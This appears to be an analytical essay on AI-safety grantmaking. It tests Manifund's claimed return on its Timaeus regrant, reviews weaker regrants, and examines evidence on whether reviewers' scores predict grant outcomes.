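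ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, is probably the best case for regranting. It was running on $35,000 a year when Joel Becker and Evan Hubinger gave it slightly more than that. Manifund was its first outside funder, and Becker thought philanthropists avoided the subject because they lacked expertise and feared the politics. ChinaTalk grew from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000 by 2025, and it covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media did. It is still unclear how much a well-informed newsletter reduces the risk from AI.

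### Testing the Timaeus calculation

Manifund's strongest claim is that the grant to Timaeus alone justifies all its regranting so far. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it had been a startup:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors and $455,000 from SFF.
2. Resolution received $160 million in 2026. Manifund credits 20% of this, or $32 million, to Timaeus.
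3. $32 million is 53 times $599,700.
4. The regrantors' $143,000, multiplied by 53, is $7.6 million, which is more than $5.2 million.

The method treats each year's donations as the price of a fixed share of the organization. If donors paid $599,700 for that share in 2023 and $32 million in 2026, its price rose 53-fold. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
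|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | $7.6M |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | 133 | $19.1M |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | 27 | $3.8M |
| Only the guaranteed part of the grant counts | 36 | $5.15M |
| New investors take a 20% share in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 27 | $3.9M |
| The calculation stops in 2025, before the merger | 6 | $0.8M |

The result depends most on how much of the credit Timaeus deserves, and the claim fails if its share is less than about 14%. Manifund considers 20% conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. But Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the recipient as a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK's AI Security Institute, and doesn't mention Timaeus. Manifund accepts that Irving may deserve a lot of the credit.

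According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant is not guaranteed and depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Without that money, the stake is worth slightly less than Manifund's total spending.

The row about new investors accounts for dilution, which Manifund leaves out. When a startup sells new shares, its earlier investors each own a smaller part of the company. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same percentage of the company every year. If that percentage was more than about 12%, the stake is worth less than $5.2 million.

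An investor would also compare the return with the rest of the market. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety and related work in 2024 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times as much. Dividing Manifund's multiple by six to adjust for that growth leaves a stake worth about $1.3 million. That would still be an excellent return, but it would not pay for the whole program.

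### How much did the early money change?

All these figures measure what a later funder was willing to pay, and the early grant may have influenced that funder. Manifund says its regrantors' published reasons were helpful evidence when Timaeus applied to larger funders such as SFF. Publishing good reasons is useful, but if one funder gives partly because another did, the second grant is weaker evidence that the first was a good idea.

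In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025), a member of Manifund's staff, made the more modest claim that Timaeus would probably have received its other funding anyway, and that the regrantors had helped it start several months sooner and with more financial security. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, also said that the early money let the team start months earlier, but he was "pretty sure" that it had played a significant role in winning later grants.

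Austin Chen recalled that the regrantors all thought Timaeus and Apollo were obviously good, but each waited for someone else to fund them. His account makes the discovery look less remarkable, and suggests that another regrantor would have stepped in if Hubinger had not. In that case, the main benefit was speed. Getting funding a few months earlier may be very valuable if advanced AI is close, but estimating that value is different from crediting Manifund with a share of everything Timaeus later became.

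Manifund can reasonably reply that a list of successes is the right kind of evidence for a program like this. A failed grant normally costs only the amount granted, so one success worth more than $5.2 million would justify all the spending, even if every other project failed. This argument is valid as long as the failures did no harm and the success is measured by what the grant changed, which the price in step 4 does not show.

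A single success also can't show how often the program will have another. Regrantors had supported 201 projects by July 2026. Even if the true rate of success on this scale were one project in 200, there would be a 37% chance that the next 200 included none. The 53-fold return is therefore less useful to donors deciding next year's budget than it seems.

### Regrants that Manifund liked less

Richardson also named three regrants that seemed poor fits for the program. Leopold Aschenbrenner had given $200,000 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, for a confidential benchmark that might speed up AI development. Adam Gleave had given $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy organization that Richardson feared was growing too fast for its leaders' experience. Hendrycks had given $250,000 for the magazine.

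Regrantors put $550,000 into these three grants, which a Manifund employee found disappointing. That is almost three times the roughly $189,000 they put into Richardson's three favorites (Timaeus, ChinaTalk and an annual overview of AI safety research). Chen noticed that the disappointing grants were all large and went to established organizations, and that each came from a single, very busy regrantor.

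But the post did not really review outcomes. Chen stressed that the three grants were not necessarily bad, only poor examples of what regranting can do that other funding can't. The magazine had launched two weeks before. Gleave still supported the SaferAI grant, partly because SaferAI couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money. Richardson called the post "low-confidence, hot takes".

Its most candid discussion of results is about one of the favorites, the 2024 edition of the research overview. Two regrantors gave the project $9,000, and other donors added $17,000. The overview received about half as many upvotes as the previous edition, and a planned report for policymakers never appeared. Richardson would still have supported the project knowing this, but Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less sure that it had been a particularly good grant.

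### Do evaluators' scores predict results?

No one seems to have checked whether grants that managers made using explicit estimates turned out better than those they made on intuition, and the LTFF kept no public record of which were which. The closest evidence comes from science funding, where researchers have compared reviewers' scores with how often other scientists cited the resulting papers.

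Findings are mixed on how well reviewers' scores predict a grant's results. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) examined a program that received 2,063 applications and funded 227. Over eight years, the scores correlated moderately with the funded projects' citations. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) examined a far larger sample, 102,740 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that reviewers had placed in the top fifth. An earlier analysis of the NIH data had found that better scores went with more citations, but Fang and colleagues found that within this top group, scores were a poor guide to which grants would be productive.

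Scores can predict success across all applications even if they correlate only weakly with success among funded projects. Suppose the correlation across all applications is 0.5, where 1 would be perfect prediction. If a funder supports only the top-scoring fifth, the correlation among funded projects falls to about 0.26 under standard statistical assumptions, because the projects with low scores are missing. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) found this problem and two other problems in NIH data. Projects funded despite slightly worse scores were not typical of projects with those scores, and the institutes negotiated with applicants to fix weaknesses that reviewers had found.

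The same would apply to the LTFF, which in 2023 and 2024 approved about 24% of the applications that passed its first screening. Even if its scores separated strong applications from weak ones well, a follow-up of grantees alone might find almost no connection between scores and results, so a fair test would have to include applicants the fund rejected.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) describes a 2012 experiment in which two randomly chosen panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. In a 2017 study of panels like the NIH's, discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced it between panels. So the LTFF may have lost less than Bergal feared when its managers stopped discussing most grants, although agreement between panels doesn't mean their judgments are correct.

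The other finding is more worrying for funders that hope for rare successes. A 2018 review of 105 studies, also cited in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, concluded that peer review predicts later results weakly, if at all, and that its best-documented effect is to disadvantage innovative proposals. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026), which ranks researchers in Ireland, likewise found that those who win money from review panels are not necessarily the most influential in their fields. This gives some support to letting one enthusiast decide, as Manifund does, but no one has shown that individual enthusiasts choose better than panels.

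These studies also measure success by citations, which the LTFF's managers were not trying to maximize. A reviewer's score is an overall judgment, much like the LTFF's scores from −5 to +5. If such judgments predict results poorly, a written estimate might do better because the evaluator has to consider the cost and what would happen without the grant. But it might not, because the same evaluator supplies the numbers.

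A fund could test whether written estimates improve its decisions by choosing at random which applications get one, then following up all the applicants some years later. If 15% of grants succeeded when managers relied on intuition and 25% when they also wrote an estimate, the fund would need about 250 grants of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Those 500 grants would take roughly two years at the LTFF's busiest pace. If most of the value comes from one grant in a hundred, about five of the 500 would be that valuable, too few to show which method finds such grants more often.
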